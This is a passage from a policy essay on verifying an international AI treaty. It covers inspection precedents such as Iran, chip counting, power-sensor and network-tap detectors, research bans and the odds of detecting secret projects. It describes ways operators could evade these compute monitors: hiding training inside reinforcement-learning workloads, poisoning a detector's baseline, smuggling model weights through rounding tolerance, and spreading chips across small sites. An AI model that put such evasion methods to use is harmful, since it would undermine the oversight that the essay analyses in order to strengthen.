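Iran is the most troubling case because the military response to its breach ended the inspections. Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily. The agency had "no indication" of a systematic programme to build a weapon, according to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*, but Grossi had repeatedly said he could not be sure the enrichment was entirely peaceful. On 12 June the board found Iran in breach of its obligations over undeclared material and sites. Israel began bombing the next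 day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency then withdrew its inspectors for their safety. These dates come from the agency's November 2026 report, whose text the Iranian site Tabnak published. Iran accused Grossi of giving Israel an excuse to attack, according to The National's *Rafael Grossi hits out at 'absent' UN in global wars* (2026).

In July 2026 Grossi told RIA Novosti that his inspectors were already formally entitled to return, but that their access depended in practice on talks between Washington and Tehran. By November they had seen only the power station at Bushehr, and the agency could no longer say where the enriched uranium was. The agency's board had referred Iran to the Security Council in September, 15 months after the finding and after a second war had begun (Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

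Inspectors can often honestly say only that they cannot be sure, and with AI this would be their usual finding. States would then decide for themselves how to respond. MIRI's draft treaty lets its council recommend force as a last resort, so a country that admitted AI inspectors would have to consider that an inconclusive report might lead to an attack. Iran now argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it.

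### A club or everyone

In the IPS Journal article, the former OECD official points out that governments can build institutions quickly when they want to. They created the International Energy Agency after the oil shock of 1973 and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. The article recommends first deciding what an AI body has to do, then giving it the experts and budget to do it. The FATF began with a small founding group, though the article does not call for one. The G7 set it up with 16 members, and it published forty recommendations within a year. In 2000 it listed 15 non-member countries and territories as uncooperative. It added others later, and by 2006 all had changed enough to be removed.

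The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) shows that a club of countries can act fast and reach well beyond its members. Many more countries now have a law against money laundering, but it is less clear that laundering fell as much. The listed countries also had no vote on the standards, and complied because they needed access to the big financial centres, all of which were inside the club.

That last condition is the hard one to meet for AI. A club that included the United States and China would cover most of the world's AI computing power with only a few members. The signatories of the Norwegian-Finnish Call include the leaders of Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, according to Hindustan Times. Their support gives the Call some legitimacy outside the West, but neither of the two leading AI powers signed. The states most willing to start an AI watchdog are mostly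 not the ones it would need to monitor. Power does not guarantee that a club will work either. When Trump tried to upgrade an American-led AI alliance in November, he met resistance from Europe, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026).

Euronews reports that Guterres wants a globally inclusive framework, and he told the Barbados summit that governance must evolve "just as quickly as the technology itself" (The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026). These goals are in tension because a universal body would be slower to agree on anything, and the Stimson Center observes that the UN designed many of its procedures in the age of the telegram. But a universal body could cover the small state where a developer rents a data centre to escape a smaller club's rules, and states would find it harder to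 dismiss its standards as somebody else's.

A club that publishes its entry conditions and admits any country that meets them would get some of both advantages. It could borrow the "consensus minus one" rule from the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, which stops a country from blocking its own assessment by itself. The rule needs more than a few members, so it would not suit MIRI's council of two. Members would also need officials with similar jobs to represent them. Central bankers and bank supervisors do this on the Basel Committee, which sets banking standards, but few countries have an AI ministry, and none of those ministries can investigate or punish companies.

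### The functions that hold up best

The incident register withstands the objections best. It needs no access to weights, and it can start with a few countries and grow. It would still be useful if a great power stayed out, because victims as well as developers can report incidents. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed the July attack before OpenAI had noticed it. The register also resembles a system that Washington and Beijing have discussed for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Some states and companies would hide their accidents, but having an incomplete register would be more useful than having none.

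Common methods for testing models would work nearly as well without a treaty. A body can still revise them, publish most of them, and let the EU and other large markets require them of any developer that wants to sell there. Scientific assessment can also continue without a treaty, as the UN panel already does it.

The case for certifying national regulators depends on whether the countries that make chips take part. The case for inspection is stronger than its critics allow when a government wants to prove that it is keeping a promise, as South Africa did, but weak when a government only tolerates it. Global licensing and a single joint laboratory have the weakest case because they would concentrate the most power in the body that companies and great powers have most reason to capture. A licensing agency would also have to approve or refuse models without an accepted measure of danger.

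A register and tests would not stop anyone from building superintelligence. An agreement to ban or pace it needs inspectors inside American and Chinese data centres, and inspection is the watchdog function that depends most on the two countries' consent.

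## Checking chips and training runs

To check a limit on training, inspectors would need to know how many AI chips factories have made, where those chips are, and what they are computing. Someone trying to cheat would need to defeat only one of these checks. For example, if a chip is never counted, inspectors won't know to look for it or check what it is computing.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out a design that much later work builds on. Software in each chip would occasionally save a copy of the neural-network weights in the chip's memory. The owner would keep a record of every training run, including its data and settings, so that inspectors could check whether the run would have produced the saved weights. Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could build up an unrecorded stock.

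Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If a forbidden run used 1% of an operator's chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The same sample size works for ten thousand chips or a million, but only if the inspectors know about all of them.

### How large a hidden cluster matters

MIRI's draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. The estimate that such a cluster needs about a week for 10²² FLOP comes from dividing by the chips' full speed:

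10²² ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) = 625,000 seconds.

The same division gives the other times below.

| H100s | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 week | 2 years | 198 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 4 months |

At 40% of full speed, every run takes two and a half times as long. Sixteen chips would then need about five years to reach the draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, so a single cluster of that size poses little threat. About 300 H100s, which would cost around $9 million at 2025 prices, would exceed the cap in three months. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the cap, would take about 8,000 H100s a year.

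A hidden cluster therefore starts to matter at a few hundred H100s, and several thousand would be a grave breach. These numbers fall as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, then after three years 11 chips, which is below the draft's limit, could do what 300 do now.

Newer chips also make a cluster easier to hide. Nvidia's B300 runs about 2.25 times as fast as an H100 in the same number format. Sixteen B300s at full speed would need three days for 10²² FLOP and between ten and eleven months for 10²⁴. The draft counts in H100-equivalents, so it would allow only seven B300s outside monitored sites, fewer than the eight in a standard server. 133 B300s could match the 300 H100s that could break the cap in three months, and they would fit in two of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

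### Counting the chips that factories make

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, MIRI's Aaron Scher guesses that about three factories fabricate the processors for all leading AI chips. Inspectors stationed there could count the silicon wafers going in and the chips coming out, and record each chip's serial number. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose then tracking random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, checking who owns them and where they are.

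A factory could cheat by reporting good chips as defective, since every production line scraps some. Inspectors could watch the rejects being destroyed, compare the scrap rate with that of similar products, and count the memory that other companies supply for each AI chip. A factory might instead make AI chips under another product's name, but this would be hard to hide. A specialist told Baker and colleagues that changing a chip's design normally requires several layers of approval and leaves a paper trail.

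The chip count would have to be very accurate. Feith (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee, cited an estimate that US production in 2026 would be equivalent to about 6.89 million B300 chips. At that rate, making the 133 chips that could break MIRI's cap in three months would take ten minutes. A count that missed one chip in a thousand would leave out about 6,900 chips, enough to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in roughly six months.

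The same estimate puts Huawei's output at only 1–2% of the American figure. That would leave China in a weak position in a race, but it still comes to at least 150,000 H100-equivalents a year, which is plenty for a secret project. Inspectors would therefore need the same access to Chinese factories as to Taiwanese ones.

### Finding the chips that exist

Counting chips at the factory would miss those already sold. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023. To find the chips already sold, governments would start with sales records and a legal duty to report, then compare the declared sites with electricity use and satellite images.

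Large data centres are easy to find, partly because companies advertise them. Scher notes in his talk that an H100 uses about as much power as an average home, so 50,000 of them use as much as a town. But 300 use only as much as a large housing estate, and an ordinary factory could use that much too. Satellites can spot cooling equipment and new power lines, but a data centre would be harder to spot underground, underwater or inside a building that already uses a lot of electricity.

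Chips could also help prove their own location. A server at a known location sends a chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. If someone moved a chip from Singapore to Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, its replies to a server in Singapore would take at least 38 milliseconds.

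A smuggler who extracted the key could put it in a cheap device near the server and send the chip elsewhere. Scher and colleagues point out that an owner could also refuse to install the software, and they conclude that inspectors must know where a chip is before they can trust any data it sends. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) says that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if states let them in.

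Video is a cheaper substitute for a visit. An inspector tells an employee with a camera which aisle to walk down and which serial numbers to show. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates these remote walkthroughs as relatively established and of medium effectiveness. But an operator with two similar halls could move chips from one to the other between inspections. To prevent this, inspectors would need to see both halls at once or put seals on the equipment.

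Current export controls show how slowly paper records can expose smuggling. In 2024, the US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The department asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and its agents later checked sites in person with Singapore police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal inquiry, which was still open in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). In two years, a cluster of 300 H100s could break MIRI's cap about eight times.

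Megaspeed also rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies. A location check would find those chips where they should be, even though the customer is in China. The US government tried to close this gap on 16 November with a rule requiring overseas data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries to identify their end users. UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers* gave the planned threshold as roughly 750 H100s. That may suit an export rule, but 750 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 39 days.

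### Telling training from ordinary use

Once inspectors know where a chip is, they have to find out whether it is training a model or running one. The simplest method is to inspect the site. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) proposes that inspectors check chip identifiers, activity logs and the records of large training runs, and that they stay permanently at some sites. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that an unapproved run would be extremely difficult to hide if inspectors could also question employees and use AI agents to search company data. That is plausible for a company where not all the staff are helping to hide the run, but less convincing for a government that controls the logs, the staff and the building.

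Inspectors can make training difficult by limiting the speed of the links between groups of chips. During training, these groups process different data and then exchange corrections to the model's weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, every exchange moves 200 gigabytes. Over a link of one gigabit a second, each exchange would take 27 minutes, and 100,000 exchanges would take five years. Serving users needs much less bandwidth, because the chips send out only text. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) assumes data rates for large clusters at which 64 chips would fill only about a fifth of the same link.

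Developers can get around the limit by exchanging corrections less often. If they exchanged them once every hundred steps, the five years of waiting would shrink to less than three weeks. Inspectors could tighten the limit, but a tight enough limit would also slow ordinary use.

Cankaya and colleagues propose network taps, devices that record the data passing through a cable. Theirs would sit on every connection between a data centre and the outside world and work as follows:

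1. The tap overwrites unused parts of each data packet and sends packets out on a fixed schedule, so the operator cannot hide messages in the formatting or timing.
2. It computes a hash of the contents, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal them.
3. Only the hashes go to the inspectors. The operator receives a copy through a glass splitter in the fibre and can confirm that nothing else has left.
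4. Inspectors later choose hashes at random. The operator must send the matching data to a closed facility, where computers repeat the calculation and compare the results.

If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks will find at least one false record with 96% probability.

The weak point is the last step. When two computers run the same model, tiny rounding differences can change a word, so the comparison has to allow some mismatch. A cheat can hide about 0.1 bits of information per token in that allowance. In the worst case, with 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, this adds up to

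200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second,

which is enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that makes a model's output exactly repeatable would close most of the gap, and DeepSeek has published some. The tap would also miss forbidden work whose results stayed inside the building.

Inspectors can also rerun samples of training, as Shavit suggested. The operator hands over saved versions of the model and the data used between them, and the inspectors rerun a few randomly chosen segments. An operator might forge records of training that never took place, to hide other uses of its chips. Baker and colleagues list developing better tests for such forgeries among the unsolved research problems.

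### Listening to the power supply

The most concrete progress in 2026 came from measuring the electricity a chip draws. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. A program that learned from some of the recordings could tell training from other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in the recordings it learned from. Training leaves a recognisable trace in the power draw when the chip updates the model's weights.

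*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) takes a similar approach, using readings that Nvidia chips already report, so it needs no new equipment. But an operator could falsify those readings, whereas the inspector owns the probe. Both teams also tried to fool their own detectors. The most successful trick was to mix other work with a light form of training that adjusts a small add-on instead of the whole model. This cut detection to 43% in Rahman and Tajdari's tests and to between 48% and 88% in Gargiulo and Kulp's, although a second test by the latter pair brought it back to at least 98%.

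A detector trained to recognize known ways of cheating may miss new ones. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) described a detector trained only on the declared work, which was answering users and idling. It raised an alarm at anything else. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, with a typical delay of three seconds.

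The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on a single chip. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would have more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would therefore have to look for alarms on many chips at once, which a large training run should produce.

An operator can also sabotage the detector while it is learning. Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows of supposedly honest work used to set the alarm level. The detector then missed all the best-disguised training, with no sign of a fault. It still caught undisguised training, so an easy test would not have revealed the problem. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the chip while recording its normal behaviour, and later test the detector with well-disguised training.

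Kimpson used one chip and a model with 168 million weights, roughly a thousandth the size of a large modern one. He didn't test his detector against cheats who adapted their methods to it. His result is good evidence that the power supply carries the necessary information, but much weaker evidence that detection would work in a data center where thousands of chips serve many different models.

### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

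All these methods assume that training a model looks different from using it. Reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to reason and to act as agents, weakens that assumption. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, and a chip does the same work when producing an attempt as when running the model for a customer.

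*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes how a developer could exploit this. The developer uses 95% of its chips, in a monitored data centre, to generate attempts, and the other 5%, at a secret site, to calculate the changes to the weights. Training might continue almost as efficiently as before, and a project that needed 10,000 H100s would have to hide only 500. Limits on data links would not help much, because the attempts are text, which needs little bandwidth. Sensors at the monitored site would not detect any training, because none would happen there.

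However, the operator has to bring the new weights back to the monitored site, where inspectors can check for them by rerunning a sample of the site's work on the declared model. If the operator has secretly changed the weights, the results will not match. To avoid detection, the operator might declare each new version as a routine update. A treaty would therefore need to bar sites from loading new weights without a record of approved training, which would burden companies that update their products every few weeks.

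Even this rule would not catch a developer who kept the monitored model unchanged and used its answers to train a different model at the secret site. To prevent that, inspectors would have to track the model's output after it leaves the building, which is hardly possible for a service with millions of users. Finding the secret site therefore matters more as reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of training.

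### Many small sites

A government could also spread its chips across many small sites instead of using one large secret one. MIRI's draft would not require monitoring at a site with only 16 H100s, and 63 such sites would have about 1,000 chips in total. Under ideal conditions, those chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. If slow connections reduced them to a tenth of their full speed, they would need less than four months. The chips would cost about $31 million, which is little for a state.

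Memory currently limits the size of the model a developer can train at one site. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a model with 100 billion weights needs 1.6 terabytes. Sixteen H100s have only 1.3 terabytes, so the developer would have to split the model between sites or choose a smaller one. Seven of the newer B300s have about 2 terabytes, which is enough for the whole model, without exceeding the limit.

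The draft prohibits this scheme, because its limits on training apply wherever the chips are. It also restricts research on spreading training across unmonitored sites. But inspectors visiting large data centres would not detect the violation. Baker and colleagues think ownership checks and whistleblowers would still work, because someone has to buy the chips and run the sites. A treaty could therefore require owners to register every data-centre chip, even in small clusters, and reserve inspections for larger clusters. Registration would reveal if one buyer had acquired 1,000 chips in batches of 16, unless the buyer used dozens of front companies.

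No available method works below that level. Shavit left consumer graphics cards out of his system because, like Scher and colleagues, he did not want anyone to monitor home computers. He accepted that, with some chips outside the system, it can't detect training runs below a certain size.

### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

The verification methods that states could use soonest reveal the most secrets, because they rely on inspectors who read logs and talk to engineers. Network taps and sealed facilities reveal far fewer, but they are not ready to use.

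Baker and colleagues suggest a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both sides guard for different reasons. The inspecting side supplies and runs the computers, so it can trust the results. The inspected side controls the building, the cables and everyone who leaves. The inspected side brings in the model, the inspectors' tests run on it, and only an agreed amount of information may come out, perhaps a single yes or no. An AI system could examine the model, since its operators can erase its memory afterwards. It would have to be reliable enough for the task and trusted by both sides.

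The monitoring equipment is itself a risk, because a tap could contain a hidden transmitter or a switch that shuts down the data centre. Baker and colleagues would use simple, published designs that both sides had examined, and let the operator take apart randomly chosen devices. Cankaya and colleagues avoid relying on any component that both sides have to trust. When their device needs random numbers, for example, each side commits to a secret number, both reveal their numbers, and the device combines them, so that neither side can choose the result.

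Military data centres are harder to check. An enemy could use a list of their locations to choose targets, and even their power use could reveal that a command was preparing an operation. But if the treaty exempted them, a government that wanted to cheat would do its training there. Limiting the speed of their network links might be the least intrusive compromise, because an inspector can check that a cable is too slow for a large training run without learning anything about the work done there. The host country's officials could accompany the inspector throughout, as they do in nuclear inspections. The inspector would still have to search for hidden cables and count the chips, and an army may refuse to allow even that.

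### What works now and what needs development

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI. Seven use on-site inspectors, and four use monitoring features built into the chips, which are a less mature technology.

| Method | State of development | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, cameras and chip counts | Usable now | Access, staff and secrecy |
| Remote video walkthroughs | Relatively established | Only medium effectiveness |
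| Power sensors | Laboratory tests on single chips | Large clusters and cheats who adapt |
| Network taps | Design and a software simulation | No working device yet |
| Repeating samples of work | Partly developed | Forged records and the need for trusted clusters |
| Limits on links | Early research | Training methods that communicate less |
| Monitoring built into chips | Not secure enough | Existing chips may need replacing |

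*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls physical inspection "currently deployable", but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) think that states could verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, which would include building and installing special equipment.

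The cost of checking chips depends heavily on the method. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of their network tap to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Baker and colleagues think close monitoring might require a sensor or tap for every data-centre chip, which would mean millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise. Security features inside the chips could give the most precise information, but researchers have repeatedly broken such features, and manufacturers often cannot repair a flaw in a finished chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each, for example, would cost $120 billion.

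Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checks. Three are technical (features in the chips, network taps, and sensors combined with repeated work), and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the technical layers until researchers solve the remaining problems. They designed the system for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. That scale is about right for catching a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but a cluster of 300 H100s could break MIRI's cap and still be smaller than the projects the system was designed for.

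AI Frontiers is therefore right that states could begin a slowdown with existing methods, if the aim is to stop large, declared data centres from training openly. A cap as low as 10²⁴ FLOP needs much finer detection, and few people have been paid to develop it. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one of the main lines of research on secure monitoring hardware, which is about the price of 140 H100s.

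The United States and the Soviet Union tested monitoring equipment before a treaty depended on it. In 1988 their scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare ways of checking the 150-kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. The treaty entered into force in 1990, 16 years after it was signed. For AI, each country could install sensors and taps on a few racks of its own chips and invite the other to try to hide a training run on them.

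## Checking research and finding secret projects

A treaty could monitor every large data centre and still grow weaker each year, because researchers would keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips. This research often needs very few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ FLOP. Both figures fall below the monitoring limits in MIRI's draft treaty, so its chip controls would miss this work.

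Scher and colleagues want research restrictions to slow these gains and to hold back other approaches to AI, which might need far less computing power than today's neural networks.

Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large model, so developers have to test the promising ones again at greater scale. This helps inspectors, because a secret group could invent a better algorithm on eight chips but would need many more to find out whether it worked in a large model.

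### Who would do forbidden research

Aaron Scher's paper examines how governments could check compliance with a research ban, without settling what the ban should cover. It considers three kinds of violator: a state with excellent security and perhaps a hidden data centre, a well-known AI company that generally obeys the law, and academics or hobbyists who break the rules out of conviction. The last group would probably make slow progress unless it found a completely new approach.

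Scher and colleagues assume that few people can advance AI. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 research staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have some technical knowledge of AI. An agency could regularly interview 5,000 people, but not millions.

Scher informally guesses that a ban would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most researchers and investors obey the law. If progress slowed in proportion, then at 10% of the effort, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would become a gain of about 12%, and a hundredfold improvement would take about 42 years instead of about four.

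That estimate could be wrong if AI systems took over the research. Scher thinks they may do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time a treaty takes effect. Anyone can copy an AI system that does research, and a small model that runs on a home computer is much harder to find than a person. But monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

### Twenty-eight ways of checking

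Scher describes 28 methods and ranks them informally, without measuring how well they work. The table gives his view of the main ones. The costs in the last column are partly inferred from how each method operates.

| Method | How well it would work | Cost in privacy or security |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Among the best ways to find a secret project, and available now | Low |
| Intelligence gathering | Also among the best, but research leaves fewer traces than a weapons programme | Spying on people who may be innocent |
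| Interviews with researchers | Easy to start, but people can lie | Foreign officials question a country's scientists |
| Tracking key staff and their devices | Useful at known companies | High, since it covers people's daily work |
| Automatic review of code | Among the best at known companies, if nobody tricks the reviewing AI | Moderate; the reviewer can report only violations |
| Checking what chips compute | Covers only chips that inspectors know about, and needs more development | Could expose users' requests |

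Whistleblowers need a safe way to report and a reason to take the risk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. MIRI's draft offers whistleblowers and their families asylum and voids any contract that forbids them to speak. Scher and colleagues are less sure about cash rewards, because a government may see them as paying its citizens to betray their country.

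*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says interviews with researchers could begin within a year, and recommends holding them on neutral ground with guarantees of safety. MIRI's draft lets the researcher's own government oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. These ideas conflict because a scientist is unlikely to expose a government's project in front of one of its officials. In early 2003 many Iraqi scientists refused to talk to UN inspectors without an official or a tape recorder in the room.

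Intelligence agencies could look for unusual hiring, chip rentals and researchers who stop publishing. Scher would add search warrants, as well as sting operations against people willing to join or supply a secret project. An international judge accepted by the host country could approve the warrants. He also lists lie detectors, though scientists have not established that they are reliable.

Known AI companies would face closer checks. Inspectors could work there full time, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could read all the code and experiment logs and alert a human only when it found something forbidden. Companies could register research plans in advance and submit papers before publication. They could also have five employees from different departments sign a statement that the company is doing no forbidden work. This would be easy to do but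 would not stop a competent cheat. If a company's new model performed better than expected from the computing power and methods the company had declared, inspectors would know to look further.

Reviewing the code of every training run in monitored data centres would make secret research less useful. A group that found a better algorithm on a few hidden chips could not use it in a large monitored data centre without showing it to the inspectors. Scanning users' requests could also catch attempts to make an existing model do forbidden research, but people could disguise those requests.

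Scher thinks hidden data centres are the hardest problem, because they can run both the experiments and the AI researchers. He is unsure how easy a research ban would be to verify, and shares the concern that governments could misuse these powers. Whistleblowing is the least intrusive method and one of those he rates best against secret projects, so a treaty could start there and add employee surveillance only if necessary.

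### A medical paper and an idea

Suppose a hospital team finds a way to train a tumour detector with a tenth of the usual computing power. Under MIRI's draft, it matters whether the method would also greatly reduce the computing power needed to train general-purpose AI. A method that relies on the symmetry of the human chest is clearly legal. But a better way to adjust a network's weights might also work for a language model, and a model that now takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train would then fit under the treaty's cap of 10²⁴.

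The team may not know which kind of trick it has found, and the obvious test, trying it on a language model, might be illegal. The treaty's technical body could run that test under supervision, but only if it noticed the paper.

Such transfers are common. In 2015 researchers in Freiburg designed a network called U-Net to outline cells in microscope images, and image generators such as Stable Diffusion later used the same design. Google researchers presented the transformer in 2017 as a better way to translate text. A reviewer could reasonably have exempted both papers as work on specific applications, and would then have let through the transformer, one of the most important advances in AI.

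An algorithm that a researcher thinks of on a walk leaves no code or computing log. Article IX of the draft requires each country to set up a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries, but it does not say whether keeping such an idea private breaks the law. In practice, inspectors could discover the idea only if the researcher wrote it down, tested it or told somebody.

The reporting system also has a security flaw. Governments would pass the reports to the technical body, which under Article X must give the United States and China everything it receives. The two countries most able to build superintelligence would therefore get a collection of the best forbidden ideas. Negotiators could fix this by excluding such reports from the general exchange, though each power would then have to trust the staff who held them.

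### The freedom to inquire

Many scientists would object to a research ban even if inspectors could enforce it perfectly. Researchers find errors by publishing and criticising one another's work, and officials who keep a field secret also hide their own mistakes. The ban could also hinder alignment research. Training models on human ratings of their answers began partly as an attempt to make AI do what people want, and later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. An official applying Article VIII would have struggled to decide whether to encourage or forbid it.

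The American "born secret" law on nuclear information shows why critics distrust this kind of ban. Howard Morland had no access to classified documents when he wrote a 1979 article on the hydrogen bomb for *The Progressive*. He pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge still blocked the article for about six months, until a newspaper published similar information and the government dropped its case.

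Critics of the rule object that it can punish citizens for working something out themselves. It also lets officials block publication in advance, which American courts almost never allow. Critics also argue that such secrecy fails in practice once the component ideas are public, as they already are for most AI methods. The US government had a similar problem with encryption, which its export rules treated as a weapon until 1996. That year a federal judge held that computer code is a form of speech, and by then strong encryption was available around the world.

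Supporters can reply that nuclear secrecy slowed the spread of weapons even though it was imperfect. However, a country that learns how a bomb works still has to obtain uranium or plutonium, which is the harder part, whereas someone who learns a better training algorithm may already have enough chips to use it.

Biologists also restrained themselves at the 1975 Asilomar conference, where they agreed on guidelines that ruled out certain dangerous experiments with DNA. An AI treaty could begin with a similar list of banned experiments, along with limits on funding and large-scale tests. That would be easier to defend than a ban on teaching or publishing ideas, and easier to check, because large tests need many chips. It would also let efficiency improve faster than MIRI's draft is meant to allow.

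### How weak signals add up

Inspectors are more likely to find a hidden data centre if it is large. In a test described in *How to Catch a GPU*, a program that searches satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones. A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. The paper estimates that about a million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips may be impossible to trace to an owner. Investigators could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state actively concealed it, though the largest would be difficult to hide.

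No single method would therefore be enough, but several weak ones can work well together. Suppose investigators have five signals: satellite images, electricity records, purchases, intercepted messages and whistleblowers. If each has a 30% chance of revealing a secret project in a given year, and the signals are independent, the chance that all five miss it is

0.7⁵ ≈ 17%.

Investigators would find the project 83% of the time. They would need seven such signals to reach 90%, which *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) gives as the approximate IAEA target for detecting significant diversions of nuclear material.

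But the signals are unlikely to be independent, because a government that hides its purchases well will probably hide its electricity use and watch its staff too. Suppose half of all secret projects are careless, so each signal has a 50% chance of revealing them, and half are careful, which cuts the chance to 10%. The average is still 30%, but the chance that all five signals miss is now

½ × 0.5⁵ + ½ × 0.9⁵ ≈ 31%.

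Investigators would now need 16 signals for a 90% chance of detecting a project. Careful projects, which pose the greatest threat to a treaty, escape all five signals 59% of the time. If the signals were perfectly correlated, the other four would add nothing to the first, and 70% of projects would escape.

False alarms make the problem harder. Suppose investigators watch 1,000 innocent buildings in one country, and each independent signal wrongly flags 5% of them. About 226 buildings would be flagged by at least one signal, but MIRI's draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. If investigators acted only when at least two signals flagged the same building, the number of false alarms would fall to about 23. However, even with independent signals, their chance of catching a real project would fall from 83% to 47%.

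Whistleblowing depends more on staff size than any other signal does. If each of 200 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting the project in a year, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of them did. With 20 people, the chance would be 18%. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists the risk of leaks, which grows with the number of people who know, among the common objections to the idea that a company could keep such a project secret. However, AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that companies will need fewer people as AI takes over the research, and that only a few teams, the leadership and security staff will know what the newest systems can do.

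### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Even a very large staff can keep a secret under an authoritarian government. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and greatly expanded its own bioweapons programme at about the time it joined. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed vaccines and other medicines. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

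Other countries did see signs of the programme. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a weapons accident, but some respected American scientists found the official story plausible, and no inspector had the right to visit the plant. The programme's scale became clear to Western governments only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

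If the programme had an average of 20,000 staff over the 15 years before Pasechnik left, it produced one senior defector in 300,000 person-years of work. At that rate, a project with 200 people would produce one every 1,500 years. The comparison exaggerates the difficulty, because the Soviet Union had closed borders and many employees did not know what their work was for. But a 1% yearly chance per person looks far too optimistic for a state that watches its scientists closely. The case also shows that even a correct suspicion may achieve nothing if nobody has the right to inspect.

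### The inspection nobody has requested

Since 1997, the Chemical Weapons Convention has given every member the right to demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. No member had done so by July 2025, according to *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) by the OPCW, which checks compliance with the convention. Scher reported in June 2026 that the right was still unused.

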